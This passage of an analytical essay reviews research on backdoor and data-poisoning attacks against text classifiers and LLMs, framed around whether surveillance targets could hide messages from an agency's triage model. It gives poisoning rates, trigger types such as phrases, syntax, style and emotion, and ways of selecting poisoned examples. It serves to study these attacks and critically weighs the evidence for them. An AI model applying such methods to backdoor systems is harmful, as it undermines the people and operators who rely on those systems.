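| Enron | 99.4% | more than 10,000 |

The SST-2 training set had 60,614 examples, so the attack needed about 5% of that number. For MNLI, with 392,702 examples, it needed only about 0.4%. Clean accuracy hardly changed on either.

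Accuracy on Enron fell to 52.5%, which Gupta and Krishna attribute to label imbalance, since all of the more than 10,000 poisoned emails were labelled "not spam". If the test set contained about as much spam as ordinary mail, a classifier that called everything "not spam" would be about 50% accurate and have an attack success rate of 100%, with or without the trigger. The Enron result is therefore poor evidence that the attack worked, and Gupta and Krishna write elsewhere in the paper that they could not obtain high success rates on Enron with the plain clean-label attack.

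An agency would notice such a collapse if it tested the classifier on a balanced set. If few intercepted messages were of interest, overall accuracy would stay high despite the collapse, so the agency would have to check separately how many of those messages the classifier catches.

In the table, the attack needed more examples where the content predicted the label better. The three datasets also differ in size, text length and number of classes, so they can't establish a rule, but the order fits the explanation above. If the pattern holds for triage, a trigger would be hard to plant where harmless messages are plainly harmless, and easier where the classes are vague, like the "troublemaking" that one of Unit 8200's models reportedly looks for.

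### Examples that a model misreads

An attacker who cannot change the labels can still look for correctly labelled examples whose content only weakly predicts the label. Several papers have tested different ways to find such examples.

In *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2021) describe their attack as the first clean-label attack on text. It uses no trigger. The attacker picks one future message and adds correctly labelled sentences to the training data that the model represents as very similar to that message. The trained classifier then gives the message the same label as those sentences. About 40 such sentences in a training set of 6,900 were enough for a success rate near 100% on SST-2. Human annotators judged 99% to 100% of the labels correct.

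The attack works on a single message, as Gan and colleagues acknowledge, so it isn't a backdoor in the usual sense. They also used the training data and the model's internal representations to build the sentences. They trained only the classifier's final layer, which kept those representations fixed. A surveillance target may well know what he will write next month, but he doesn't have the training data or the model.

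Chen and colleagues went back to triggers. They reworded examples from the target class until a model was less sure of the correct label, although a human reader would still have chosen it, and then added the trigger. One reworded news sentence, for instance, dropped from 99% to 70% for its correct topic. That increases the gap from about 0.005 to 0.30, so the model has much more reason to use the trigger. The results below are for SST-2, with about 350 poisoned examples in a training set of 6,920:

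| Trigger | Label flipping | Clean-label | Clean-label, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered character | 88% | 54% | 83% |
| Rare word | 100% | 56% | 99% |
| Fixed sentence | 100% | 95% | 100% |

Chen and colleagues report a poisoning rate of 10% here, but that is 10% of the target class, which is 5% of the whole training set. In their news dataset, which has four classes, 10% of the target class is 2.5% of the training set. Poisoning rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers all count within the target class or all count across the whole training set.

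Rewording added little when the trigger was a fixed sentence, since even the plain clean-label attack reached at least 95% success with it on all three datasets. This matters for intercepted messages because people are more likely to repeat a whole sentence than a meaningless string of letters.

Gupta and Krishna extended the idea by using target-class examples that a model misclassifies. Because the model assigns these examples to the other class, they have nearly the same effect as flipped labels, but an annotator who checks them finds the labels correct. This attack needed about a fifth as many poisoned examples as the plain clean-label attack, and clean accuracy on Enron stayed at 99.3%. When the trigger varied from one example to the next, the attack needed about 1,000 examples, almost three times as many as with a fixed string.

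Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, left the original content alone and only changed which examples received the trigger. They trained a stand-in classifier on the full training set and chose the target-class examples whose correct label it rated least probable. Across 48 combinations of model, dataset and trigger, at a poisoning rate of 2%, this raised the average attack success rate from 42% with random choice to 68%.

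The gains were uneven. With rare words as triggers in long film reviews, selection raised the success rate on BERT from 7% to 94%, but on RoBERTa, a closely related model, the rate went from 6% to 5%. Part of the average gain may be an artefact. In six of the 48 runs with random choice, the success rate was exactly zero and clean accuracy was either 86.0% on the hate-speech data or 49.9% on film reviews. This suggests that those classifiers gave every text the same label, which would mean their training had failed. One run with selected examples shows the same pattern. Without these seven combinations, the average success rate is 49% with random choice and 69% with selection, so selection still helped by about 20 percentage points.

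### Large language models as classifiers

BERT and RoBERTa are old models, and an agency building a classifier today might start from a much larger one. In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, which they used to classify film reviews and news. With a rare string or a natural phrase as the trigger, the clean-label attack succeeded in 97% to 100% of cases, which is very high for an attack with correct labels. Label flipping succeeded in 100%. These results don't show whether a large model needs fewer clean-label examples than BERT did, because a success rate doesn't measure how many poisoned examples were used.

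Zeng and colleagues also found that the two attacks leave different traces inside a model. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features, to examine the 60 features that contributed most to each backdoor. In Gemma-2-9B, a Google model of similar size, 35 of the 60 features behind a label-flipping backdoor with a rare string became active mainly when the poisoned model processed the trigger. For the clean-label backdoor, only 10 did. Its largest group, 26 features, was already active on ordinary text, and many of these features responded more strongly to the trigger. That would make sense if correct labels mostly teach a model to attach the trigger to features it already uses for the class. The difference also affects which defences work, since one designed for label flipping may search for a separate mechanism that a clean-label backdoor doesn't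 have.

### A number of examples or a share?

An agency may hold millions of messages, so it matters whether a backdoor requires a fixed number of poisoned examples or a fixed share of the training set. A group can write 300 messages in a few days, but it could hardly write 5% of everything an agency collects.

The largest experiments on this question suggest that an attack's success depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included documents in which gibberish followed a trigger. With 250 such documents, every model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data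 as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, whether they mixed in 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

In both experiments, however, the attacker wrote the answer as well as the text. Nothing in an ordinary document predicts that gibberish will follow, so the trigger was the only cue the model could learn to associate with it. Adding clean data doesn't weaken that association, because the clean data never contradicts it. Souly and colleagues' findings therefore apply more directly to label flipping than to a writer whose harmless messages receive correct labels.

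For clean-label attacks, there is little evidence on whether success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data. Chen and colleagues got a success rate of 56% with a rare word in about 350 of 6,920 examples. Gupta and Krishna stayed below 60% with about 300 examples in a set almost nine times as large. These results are compatible with success depending on the number, but "below 60%" could mean much less, and the two teams used different training settings. Gupta and Krishna's results for MNLI and SST-2 fit neither a fixed number nor a fixed share, which suggests that the task matters too. A clear test would hold the number of poisoned clean-label examples constant and vary the amount of clean data, but none of these papers did that.

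The share of poisoned examples matters in some situations. If other people also use the trigger, the classifier learns from the proportions of harmless and sensitive messages that contain it, as in the naive Bayes example. Poisoned examples that make up a large share of the training data can upset the balance between the classes, as they apparently did on Enron, and are easier to find by inspection. An analyst who reads 100 random training examples would find about five poisoned ones in Gupta and Krishna's SST-2 set and most likely none in their MNLI set.

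The share of poisoned examples also affects how well a defence can work. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least *n* clean examples to learn, even the best defence can tolerate only about *N*/*n* poisoned examples in a training set of *N*, up to a constant factor. If *n* is 500, that would be on the order of 100 poisoned examples in a set of 50,000, and 1,000 in a set of 500,000. More clean data would then give a well-defended agency more protection. This doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues, who trained their models without any defence.

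### Which intercepts receive a label

The attackers in these papers know much more than a surveillance target would. Kirci and Gursoy's attacker can read the entire training set, Chen and colleagues' attacker can read part of it, and Gupta and Krishna's attacker needs a model trained for the same task. All of them know the classes, and every example they poison enters the training set. A surveillance target sees neither the labels nor the classifier's answers, so he can't tell which of his messages a model misclassifies. The results for the plain clean-label attack are therefore a better guide to what he could do on purpose than those for the improved versions.

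Even those numbers are optimistic for the target, because the agency may never label many of the messages it intercepts. Suppose it collects everything a man writes and labels one message in 100. To get 3,000 messages containing the trigger into the training set, he would have to write 300,000 of them, which would take more than 16 years at 50 messages a day. A group of 20 people could do it in 300 days, but a keyword search would easily find 20 people who put the same phrase in every message.

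However, analysts mostly read what the classifier has flagged, so the labelled messages are not a random sample. A harmless message that reaches an analyst is usually a false alarm, which the analyst correctly marks "of no interest". If the threshold for flagging is 50%, the gap between prediction and label is then at least 0.5, compared with 0.02 for an ordinary harmless message. So a triage system may by itself collect the kind of example that Kirci and Gursoy's attacker has to search for.

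This is mostly how a classifier should learn. If it keeps flagging talk about weddings, the analysts' corrections teach it to stop. But it may tie the correction to an arbitrary phrase that recurs in one group's false alarms, and then give that phrase too much weight in a message that is of interest. An agency that also labels a random sample of the messages below the threshold has some chance of finding such a message, but the sample would have to be large because messages of interest are rare.

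Gupta and Krishna point out that an attacker can add poisoned text to an unlabelled collection and leave the labelling to the victim's annotators. They mention this as a benefit of their method, but the writer of an intercepted message normally has this advantage already. Asking a second analyst to check the labels wouldn't remove the poisoned examples, because the labels are right.

### When the label describes the sender

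All of these papers assume that a label describes the text, but an analyst may be more interested in the person. If the agency is investigating a man, the analyst might mark everything he sends as "of interest", including the message about the ladder. The classifier would then learn to associate his habits of wording with that label. A trigger he had planted to hide his messages would instead cause the classifier to flag them, along with messages from anyone else who uses the phrase.

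The opposite error is more dangerous for the agency. Suppose analysts decide that a man is harmless and mark all his messages "of no interest" without reading each one. Some may contain violent jokes, angry remarks or real plans. The classifier would then be trained on messages that combine his usual phrases and alarming content with a harmless label, which is what a label-flipping attacker tries to arrange. In Gupta and Krishna's experiments, fewer than 300 such examples were enough to plant a backdoor. An agency can reduce this risk by recording whether each label refers to the message or its sender, and training its message classifier only on labels for messages.

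### When a program assigns the labels

A backdoor is harder to start if an agency retrains its classifier on the classifier's own predictions. The classifier labels alarming-looking messages "of interest", and the false alarms that an analyst would have corrected keep that label in the training data. If a phrase recurs in them, the classifier learns to associate it with messages of interest instead of harmless ones.

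Once a trigger has some effect, though, the same procedure can strengthen it. In the naive Bayes example, adding "bring the ladder" to a message about an attack lowered the probability that it was of interest from 91% to 31%. If a neural classifier did the same, it would label the message "of no interest", and the agency itself would add the message to the training set with the wrong label. The gap between the prediction and that label would be 0.31, about 15 times the gap for an ordinary harmless message, so retraining would push the model further in the wrong direction. Developers can slow this down by keeping only very confident predictions. The classifier here is only 69% sure that the message is harmless, so the message would stay out of the training set unless the trigger became stronger.

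The labels could also come from a different model, such as a large language model that classifies each message. The writer would then have some indirect influence on the labels, because a message that the model misclassifies enters the training set with a wrong label. If the model repeatedly misclassified messages containing the same phrase, the writer would be closer to a label-flipping attacker than to a clean-label one, although he still couldn't see whether it had worked. None of these papers tested either arrangement.

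## Can a sentence structure act as a trigger?

Classifiers can learn a sentence structure as a trigger, and an analyst can't search for a structure as they would for a fixed phrase like "bring the ladder". In the best-known experiments, however, software rewrote a large share of the training sentences and the researchers chose the labels. Someone who just habitually uses a certain sentence structure has much less influence on what a classifier learns.

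### Reducing a sentence to a template

Constituency parsing turns a sentence into a tree by dividing it into phrases, and those phrases into smaller ones, until only single words are left. For "I like apples.", the top of the tree is the whole sentence (S). The layer below contains the noun phrase (NP) "I", the verb phrase (VP) "like apples" and the full stop. The verb phrase then divides into "like" and "apples".

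Qi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Killer*, kept only the top two layers, which they call a syntactic template. For "I like apples." this is S(NP)(VP)(.), and countless other sentences have the same one. Their trigger was the template S(SBAR)(,)(NP)(VP)(.), in which SBAR stands for a subordinate clause. Such a sentence opens with a clause that begins with a word like "when" or "if", followed by a comma and the main clause. One of their examples is:

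- Before: "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer."
- After: "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure."

The message "If the shop is shut, the ladder is in the garage." has the same template as the second sentence, although they share almost no words.

### The first experiment

Qi and colleagues tested the trigger on three English datasets: film-review sentences (SST-2), tweets labelled offensive or not offensive (OLID), and news items sorted by topic (AG News). They made the poisoned examples with SCPN, a neural network that rewrites a sentence to fit a given template, and discarded rewrites that repeated words or read very unnaturally. They then trained BERT and a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads text in both directions. The attack success rate was above 90% for both models on all three datasets, and BERT's clean accuracy fell by at most 1.3 percentage points.

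These results depended on heavy poisoning. Qi and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training data, which is about 1,400 sentences in SST-2 and more than 21,000 items in AG News. They poisoned 30% for a version of BERT that they later fine-tuned on clean data, and the trigger still worked after the fine-tuning. They also gave every rewritten text the target label regardless of its content, which makes this a label-flipping attack. To match the 20% rate and the labeling in a training set of 50,000 intercepted messages, a group would need 10,000 messages with the chosen structure, and the agency would have to label the alarming ones "of no interest".

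### What the classifier learned

Rewriting a sentence can damage its meaning. For instance, SCPN turned the review fragment "over and over again" into "when you get back, it's over". A classifier might get such a sentence wrong even without a backdoor. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* by giving the rewritten test sentences to models they had trained only on clean data. The table compares their results with the success rates of Qi and colleagues' poisoned models.

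| Dataset | LSTM, poisoned | LSTM, clean | BERT, poisoned | BERT, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.1% | 47.6% | 98.2% | 25.5% |
| OLID | 98.4% | 5.3% | 99.2% | 3.8% |
| AG News | 98.5% | 4.8% | 99.9% | 6.0% |

On SST-2, poisoning accounts for about 73 percentage points of BERT's success rate and only about 46 of the LSTM's. Shen and colleagues conclude that researchers have greatly overestimated this kind of attack. That seems right for SST-2, but in their figures for the other two datasets, nearly all of the effect came from the poisoning. OLID is the most relevant of the three datasets, because tweets resemble text messages and the target class, "not offensive", resembles "of no interest".

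It is less clear that the backdoor responded to sentence structure. Qi and colleagues repeated the attack on BERT with six different templates. The attack succeeded 96.9% of the time with the subordinate-clause template, which occurred in 0.01% of the SST-2 training sentences, and 88.9% of the time with the most common template, S(NP)(VP)(.), which occurred in 32% of them. Qi and colleagues take this difference as evidence that a trigger is weaker when it overlaps with normal sentences. That is plausible, but 88.9% is surprisingly high for a structure that about a third of the clean sentences already had.

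Suppose that a training set has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, that the common template is equally frequent in both, and that rewritten sentences labelled "positive" then replace a random 20% of the set. The template now occurs in about 55% of the positive examples and 32% of the negative ones. In a naive Bayes classifier, it would favor "positive" by a factor of only 1.7, which could hardly flip nearly nine out of ten negative sentences. Some of the attack's success is explained by rewriting that damaged the sentences' meaning. The rest suggests that BERT also learned to recognise traces of the rewriting software, such as its odd phrasing.

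The same doubt applies to a test of how well each model's internal representations distinguished rewritten sentences from ordinary ones. Qi and colleagues report 97% accuracy for BERT and 78% for the BiLSTM, and attribute the difference to BERT capturing syntax better. But the ordinary sentences hadn't been through SCPN, so BERT may just have been better at detecting the traces SCPN leaves. People who write their own messages wouldn't leave these traces, so the experiment doesn't show how well a structure would work as a trigger in their messages.

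### The same trigger with correct labels

*The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025) tested the subordinate-clause trigger in a clean-label attack on RoBERTa. With poisoned examples equal to 5% of the clean training data, the attack succeeded 80.6% of the time on SST-2, 99.3% on AG News and 99.8% on Blog, a set of blog posts sorted by the author's age group. Like Kirci and Gursoy, You and Lowd used a stand-in classifier to help choose the poisoned examples, which a surveillance target couldn't do.

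Most of the labels on SST-2 probably weren't correct. Seven readers judged the sentiment of a sample of at most 20 rewrites, and their majority verdict matched the label for only 17.7% of them, compared with 92.9% for untouched sentences. Readers could answer "unclear", so some of the mismatches may be sentences with no recognisable sentiment. For example, "routine, harmless diversion and little else" had become "if it's routine, it's not there". The readers gave the rewrites an average of 2.1 out of 5 for preserving the original meaning. You and Lowd suggest that mislabeled examples contributed to the attack's success. The 80.6% therefore falls somewhere between a clean-label result and a label-flipping one, and is weak evidence of what a writer could achieve when an analyst has read the harmless messages and labelled them correctly.

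The readers didn't check the other two datasets. On Blog, a clean model put only 55.2% of posts in the correct age group out of three. A trigger should therefore be easier to plant there, and the 99.8% probably includes some posts that the clean model would have misclassified anyway.

With less poisoned training data, the attack on SST-2 mostly failed. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (You, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) reports a success rate of 26.6% at a poisoning rate of 1%, or about 70 sentences. Shen and colleagues' clean BERT, which had no backdoor, misclassified 25.5% of such rewrites, so the poisoning may not have created a backdoor at all. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different models.

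### Larger models and a second trigger

Besides sentence structure, *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* lists the choice between active and passive voice as a grammatical trigger. Hou, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger*, combined the subordinate-clause template with the subjunctive mood, which English uses for hypothetical situations. They fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter language model on 500 examples of the desired rewriting and used it instead of SCPN. The model turned "he seems to want both, but succeeds in making neither" into "Were he to aspire for both, he'd find himself achieving neither in the end." SCPN turned the same sentence into "as he seems to want, he's in trying and changing".

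They poisoned 30% of SST-2, 20% of OLID and 5% to 10% of AG News, and attached the target label to every poisoned example. These are their success rates on SST-2. For the last column, they trained the model on both triggers but rewrote the test sentences only for mood:

| Model | Structure only | Structure and mood | Mood only, in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | 93.6% | 99.7% | 86.7% |
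| Llama-3-8B | 83.6% | 99.2% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.1% | 99.8% | 89.1% |

On OLID and AG News, structure alone already succeeded in at least 96% of cases, so a second trigger could add little.

Hou and colleagues attribute the improvement between the first two columns to a second trigger. But SCPN generated the sentences in the first column and a much better model generated those in the second, so the improvement may be due to better rewriting. The last column doesn't isolate the effect of mood either. English often expresses the subjunctive with a clause such as "if I were", which may well have brought the first trigger back into many of the test sentences.

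The structure also works on models that answer requests instead of sorting texts. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, trained language models on 52,000 pairs of instructions and answers. They poisoned 20% of the pairs so that a restructured instruction received an insulting reply. The attack succeeded 96.3% of the time on Llama2-7B and 87.6% on the newer Qwen3-8B, compared with 83.5% and 48.6% when the trigger was a rare string of letters. Models trained on clean data never gave insulting replies in this test, so damage to the sentences from restructuring can't explain the insults.

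Damaged sentences did matter when the planted behavior was a refusal to answer. Llama2-7B trained on clean data already refused 33% of the restructured instructions, but only about 3% of instructions containing the rare string. The rewriting had probably made many instructions impossible to answer. For example, a question about a car's average speed had become a statement.

Kim and Lee suggest that a sentence template is easier for a model to detect than a single rare string, and that larger models detect such patterns more easily. If so, an agency couldn't solve the problem by replacing BERT with a larger model. However, Kim and Lee's experiment and Hou and colleagues' both used high poisoning rates.

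### Grammar as an accidental shortcut

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on whether a group's habitual grammar could become a shortcut without an attack. It studies whether language models associate sentence patterns with subject areas. It defines a template as a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, noun, which describes a sentence in more detail than the top of a parse tree.

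They took facts from Wikipedia and sorted them by type, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a creative work. Each type got its own sentence pattern, worded so neutrally that it gave no hint of the subject. A fact about a country, for example, might read "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an openly documented language model, on 21,606 such examples. They then tested whether the models could complete facts in the pattern they had learned for that type and in a pattern that belonged to another type:

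| Model | Usual pattern | Another type's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 93% | 42% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 92% | 51% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 94% | 40% |

The larger models depended on the pattern at least as much as the smaller ones. When the researchers replaced key words with antonyms, which changed what the sentence claimed, the models still gave the original answer 90% to 93% of the time. But when the researchers filled the pattern with random words of the right parts of speech, accuracy fell to between 13% and 24%. Accuracy should have stayed high if the models had relied on grammar alone, so they apparently also needed some of the familiar wording, or at least a fluent sentence.

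Shaib and colleagues looked for the same effect in finished models by varying the wording of instructions for classifying the sentiment of tweets. When the instructions used synonyms, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% on patterns the researchers counted as familiar and 48% on the others. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%, while Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% on both. These gaps are weak evidence of the effect because the researchers counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording. A model will tend to do better on a slight variation of a question it got right than on a variation of one it got wrong, regardless of why it got the first one right. The researchers also say they couldn't confirm that GPT-4o or Llama-4 had trained on the data in question.

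The controlled experiment is more convincing, and it needed no wrong labels. But it used exactly one sentence pattern for each type of fact, and people rarely write so uniformly. The closest match among intercepted messages might be those that follow a fixed form, such as a delivery firm's instructions to its drivers. If analysts marked thousands of them "of no interest", a classifier could learn to treat that form as a sign that a message is harmless. A group of friends would vary their sentences much more, and a classifier could learn the names and favorite words they repeat instead of their grammar.

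### From reviews and tweets to intercepted chat

Many text messages aren't full sentences. "Ladder thurs?" has no subordinate clause, and people who write "when you get there call me" often leave out the comma and full stop that Qi and colleagues' template includes. A fragment can also serve as a trigger. One fragment template that occurred in 1.4% of SST-2's training sentences reached a success rate of 95.4%. But fragments are common in chat, so they would be much worse at distinguishing one group's messages.

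The subordinate-clause template may have a similar problem. It was almost absent from the film reviews, but people who make arrangements by text often write things like "if you're late, I'll wait outside". In the earlier toy set of 9,000 harmless messages and 1,000 of interest, suppose one group wrote 200 of the harmless ones, all with this structure. If 0.01% of everyone else's messages also have it, then in naive Bayes the structure favours "of no interest" by a factor of about 20. At 2% the factor is about 2, and at 10% it is 1.2. An agency could estimate the true share by parsing a sample of its messages, if its parser could handle their spelling and dialect.

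A classifier that learns a feature of a dialect as a shortcut could misjudge messages from a whole community. Suppose a grammatical construction is common in one region, and most of the messages the agency has collected from there were sent by suspects and marked "of interest" by analysts. The classifier might then learn to flag the construction itself, including in messages from uninvolved people who speak the same way. If most of the messages were instead marked "of no interest", it might miss messages from that region that an analyst should see.

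The experiments on structural triggers by Qi, Shen, You, Hou, Kim and their co-authors all used English text, as did Shaib and colleagues' tests. English relies heavily on word order to show who did what to whom, whereas Russian does much of this with word endings, so a Russian writer can arrange the same words in several ways. In Arabic, both verb-first and subject-first sentences are normal. This flexibility gives a writer more structures to repeat, but other people's messages will also contain more of them by chance. If an agency translates messages before classifying them, the translation may have a different structure, although Qi and colleagues' trigger mostly survived translation into Chinese and back.

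## Can a writing style act as a trigger?

Classifiers have learned biblical English, internet slang and an emotional tone as triggers, sometimes from correctly labelled examples. But in these experiments software rewrote each poisoned text to fit the style, and people would find it much harder to write that consistently.

### What a style is to a classifier

A style consists of many small habits of tone, vocabulary, punctuation and rhythm. Someone might skip capital letters, write "gonna", keep sentences short and joke a lot. None of these habits is a fixed string that has to appear in every message. You and colleagues give two versions of the film-review fragment "routine, harmless diversion and little else":

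- Biblical English: "Lo, the routine, a mere diversion, lacking in substance."
- Tweet: "Total snooze. Just a mindless diversion, nothing more. #Boring"

In naive Bayes, weak evidence from several habits can add up. If a writer has eight habits, each 1.5 times as common in messages of no interest as in messages of interest, one habit barely changes the odds, but all eight together favour "of no interest" by a factor of about 26. That is slightly more than "bring the ladder" did in the smaller toy training set. A search for any one of the habits would return messages from many people. The factor of 26 is too high, though, because naive Bayes treats the habits as independent evidence, and people who write "gonna" are probably also more likely to skip capitals. A neural classifier can learn the combination itself.

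Style is a convenient shortcut because it is irrelevant to many language tasks, as *A Survey of Text Style Transfer* (2024) reports. A film review can be positive or negative whether or not it sounds like scripture. Style is more relevant to triage. Unit 8200 reportedly uses models to find people who express anger, so an angry tone is part of what the label means. Angry messages labelled "of interest" would also hinder anyone trying to make anger a trigger for "of no interest".

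Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, tested whether a model learns the style itself or just some conspicuous detail. They trained language models to give a fixed reply to instructions with an emotional tone, such as a hostile one. Then they added the outward signs of emotion to neutral instructions, and removed them from emotional ones. These are average success rates for four models on 500 instructions:

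| Test instruction | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Neutral, with capitals added | 3.4% |
| Neutral, with repeated punctuation added | 5.8% |
| Neutral, with emoji added | 31.0% |
| Neutral, with all three added | 45.3% |
| Emotional, with all three removed or normalised | 93.1% |
| Emotional, unchanged | 98.4% |

Emoji alone set off the backdoor in 54% of cases on one model, but the models had clearly learned more than the outward signs of emotion. In a separate test, emotional rewrites set off the backdoor 93% to 99% of the time, and versions rewritten without the emotion never did. Software produced both versions, so traces of rewriting can't explain the difference, though they might explain the results of the experiments on sentence structure.

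### From biblical English to a single habit

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Style of Text!*, used whole styles as triggers. They tested five, according to You and colleagues: the Bible, Shakespeare, poetry, song lyrics and tweets. Their method needed a rewriting model trained on text in the chosen style, and the results could be clumsy. When You and colleagues ran it, the film-review fragment became "Routine in their way, harmless diversions and little ones;". Shen and colleagues suspected that the rewriting sometimes changed a sentence's correct label, which would make the trigger look stronger than it was. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack on NLP Models via Linguistic Style Manipulation* (2022) also used style transfer models. It argued that inserted trigger words distort a sentence's meaning and can be removed by defences, while a style is harder to see.

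Wencong You and colleagues replaced the specialised rewriting models with GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model that can imitate a style on request. They tried 14 styles, including Jane Austen, a police officer and a sheep. With about 70 poisoned sentences, or 1% of the SST-2 training set, attacks using biblical English succeeded 92.0% of the time, compared with 19.1% for the older method. Tweets were a much weaker trigger, at 26.1% with GPT-3.5 and 11.7% with the older method.

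You et al. argue that a model learns a style as a shortcut when that style differs enough from those in the clean training data. Film reviews are often casual and rarely resemble scripture, which would explain why biblical English worked so much better.

SST-2 stores its sentences without normal capitals and with spaces before punctuation marks, so a classifier could have recognised the rewritten sentences by their tidy formatting alone. To rule this out, You and colleagues reformatted the rewrites to match. In real text messages, capitals and punctuation are part of a person's style, and a classifier could learn them too.

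As You and Lowd point out, people can easily spot a broad style such as biblical English, which combines archaic words, a formal tone, unusual word order and repetition. Their attack, AttrBkd, is meant to be less conspicuous because its trigger is just one attribute of a style. A language model, Llama 3 in the main experiments, rewrites training sentences so that they show the attribute and still fit the target label. For the tweet style, the attribute was informal language and internet slang, without the hashtags: "It's just a chill, low-key distraction and that's about it."

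The table gives their results on SST-2 with about 350 poisoned sentences, equal to 5% of the clean training data. The attack invisibility rate is the share of poisoned sentences that human readers failed to pick out.

| Trigger | Attack success rate | Attack invisibility rate |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 95.7% | 0.221 |
| Biblical English | 99.6% | 0.364 |
| One biblical attribute | 99.7% | 0.450 |
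| Tweet style | 88.2% or 95.9% | 0.543 |
| One tweet attribute | 97.3% | 0.643 |
| Conversational tone | 83.3% | 0.764 |
| Rewriting with no set style | 10.9% | 0.936 |

You and Lowd report 88.2% for the tweet style in their opening comparison but 95.9% in their detailed results. The single attribute therefore scored higher than the full style by either nine percentage points or one, depending on which figure is used.

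Rewriting with no set style is a useful control. Llama 3 wrote those sentences too, so if the classifier had learned only the model's typical phrasing, this trigger should also have worked.

Human readers also agreed with the label for at least 93% of the single-attribute rewrites, about the same as for untouched sentences, but disagreed with it for most of the subordinate-clause rewrites. AttrBkd is therefore much better evidence that a classifier can learn a backdoor from correctly labelled text.

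However, You and Lowd used a stand-in classifier to choose the most effective poisoned sentences for every attack in the table. A surveillance target couldn't do this, so he would probably need more messages to achieve the same effect.

### What human readers noticed

Seven students, all native English speakers, looked at pages of 20 sentences, half of them poisoned, and picked out the ones that stood out. Each attack was tested on 20 sentences, so each rate is based on about 140 judgements. The readers missed the single tweet attribute about 90 times, the full tweet style 76 times and the inserted sentence 31 times. The two tweet triggers differ by only about 14 judgements on 20 sentences each, too few to say precisely how much harder the single attribute is to notice.

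You and Lowd compared five existing attacks with single-attribute versions of them and report an average gain in invisibility of 15.6 percentage points. Most of that gain comes from one pair, in which replacing the inserted sentence "I watch this 3D movie" with an emphasis on 3D visuals raised the invisibility rate from 0.221 to 0.721. This arguably changes the subject matter more than the style. The other four pairs gained 7 points on average, and in one of them the single-attribute version was easier to detect than the original.

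An analyst might miss more than the students did, because the students had practised on examples and knew to look for odd sentences, while an analyst reads for meaning. On the other hand, the students had little chance to become familiar with a style, because each page contained only one sentence from each attack. An analyst who reads 50 messages from the same group would see the style repeatedly.

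Automatic measures of subtlety did not match the readers' judgements. One of them, ParaScore, rates how well a rewritten sentence preserves the original. The inserted sentence scored 0.939, the highest of any attack, although the readers caught that trigger most often. The single tweet attribute scored 0.906. Inserting a sentence leaves all the original words in place, so the two versions score as very similar even when the result is ungrammatical. You and Lowd compared the readers' judgements with two similarity measures and found no strong correlation with either. Claims that a trigger is stealthy therefore need to be tested with human readers.

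### Other datasets and weaker styles

You and Lowd also tested AttrBkd on news items and blog posts, where an attribute taken from biblical English succeeded 99.4% and 99.5% of the time, respectively. The blog posts, at 50 to 250 characters, are the closest to text messages in length. But even a clean model often gets the age group of these posts wrong, so a trigger is easier to plant there.

Poisoning 5% of these larger datasets also required far more writing, about 5,400 news items and 3,400 blog posts. The human readers saw only film reviews, so it isn't known how noticeable the triggers were in news or blogs.

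The choice of attribute made a large difference. In You and Lowd's results for 12 attributes on each dataset, success rates ranged from 59% to almost 100% on film reviews, from 42% to almost 100% on news, and from 89% to almost 100% on blogs. A trigger can therefore be weak even when software rewrites every poisoned example. Llama 3 also expressed the attributes more strongly than GPT or Mixtral, whose subtler rewrites may need more poisoned examples to work as well. People who follow a style loosely would presumably have the same problem.

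### What the attackers could control

Two 2026 studies extended style triggers to larger language models, but their attackers had powers that a surveillance target lacks.

In Liu and colleagues' study, the attacker is an outside supplier who provides a small part of the fine-tuning data. When about 1% of the data was poisoned, an emotional style worked as a trigger in 98.25% to 100% of cases on four models with about 7 billion parameters each. That meant poisoning 810 news items, or 55 examples in a smaller set of questions. In a further test on news, with 0.5% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded at least 99.9% of the time on seven models.

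The supplier chooses the labels but doesn't control the training. For instance, the supplier labelled emotional news items "sports" whatever they were about. Because this is a label-flipping attack, the low poisoning rates don't show what correctly labelled messages could do.

*Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker controls the model itself and publishes it for others to use, for example to answer customer-support tickets. In one version of the attack, the model comes with hidden instructions to behave differently when it receives text in a certain style. Given such instructions, GPT-4 added the attacker's web link to 90% of its replies to tickets written in biblical English. This attack didn't require adding anything to the training data, so the result is weak evidence about poisoned intercepts.

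In another version, the attacker fine-tuned the model on data of which 20% was poisoned and changed the training objective to reinforce the backdoor. The change made a large difference on Llama-3.1-8B:

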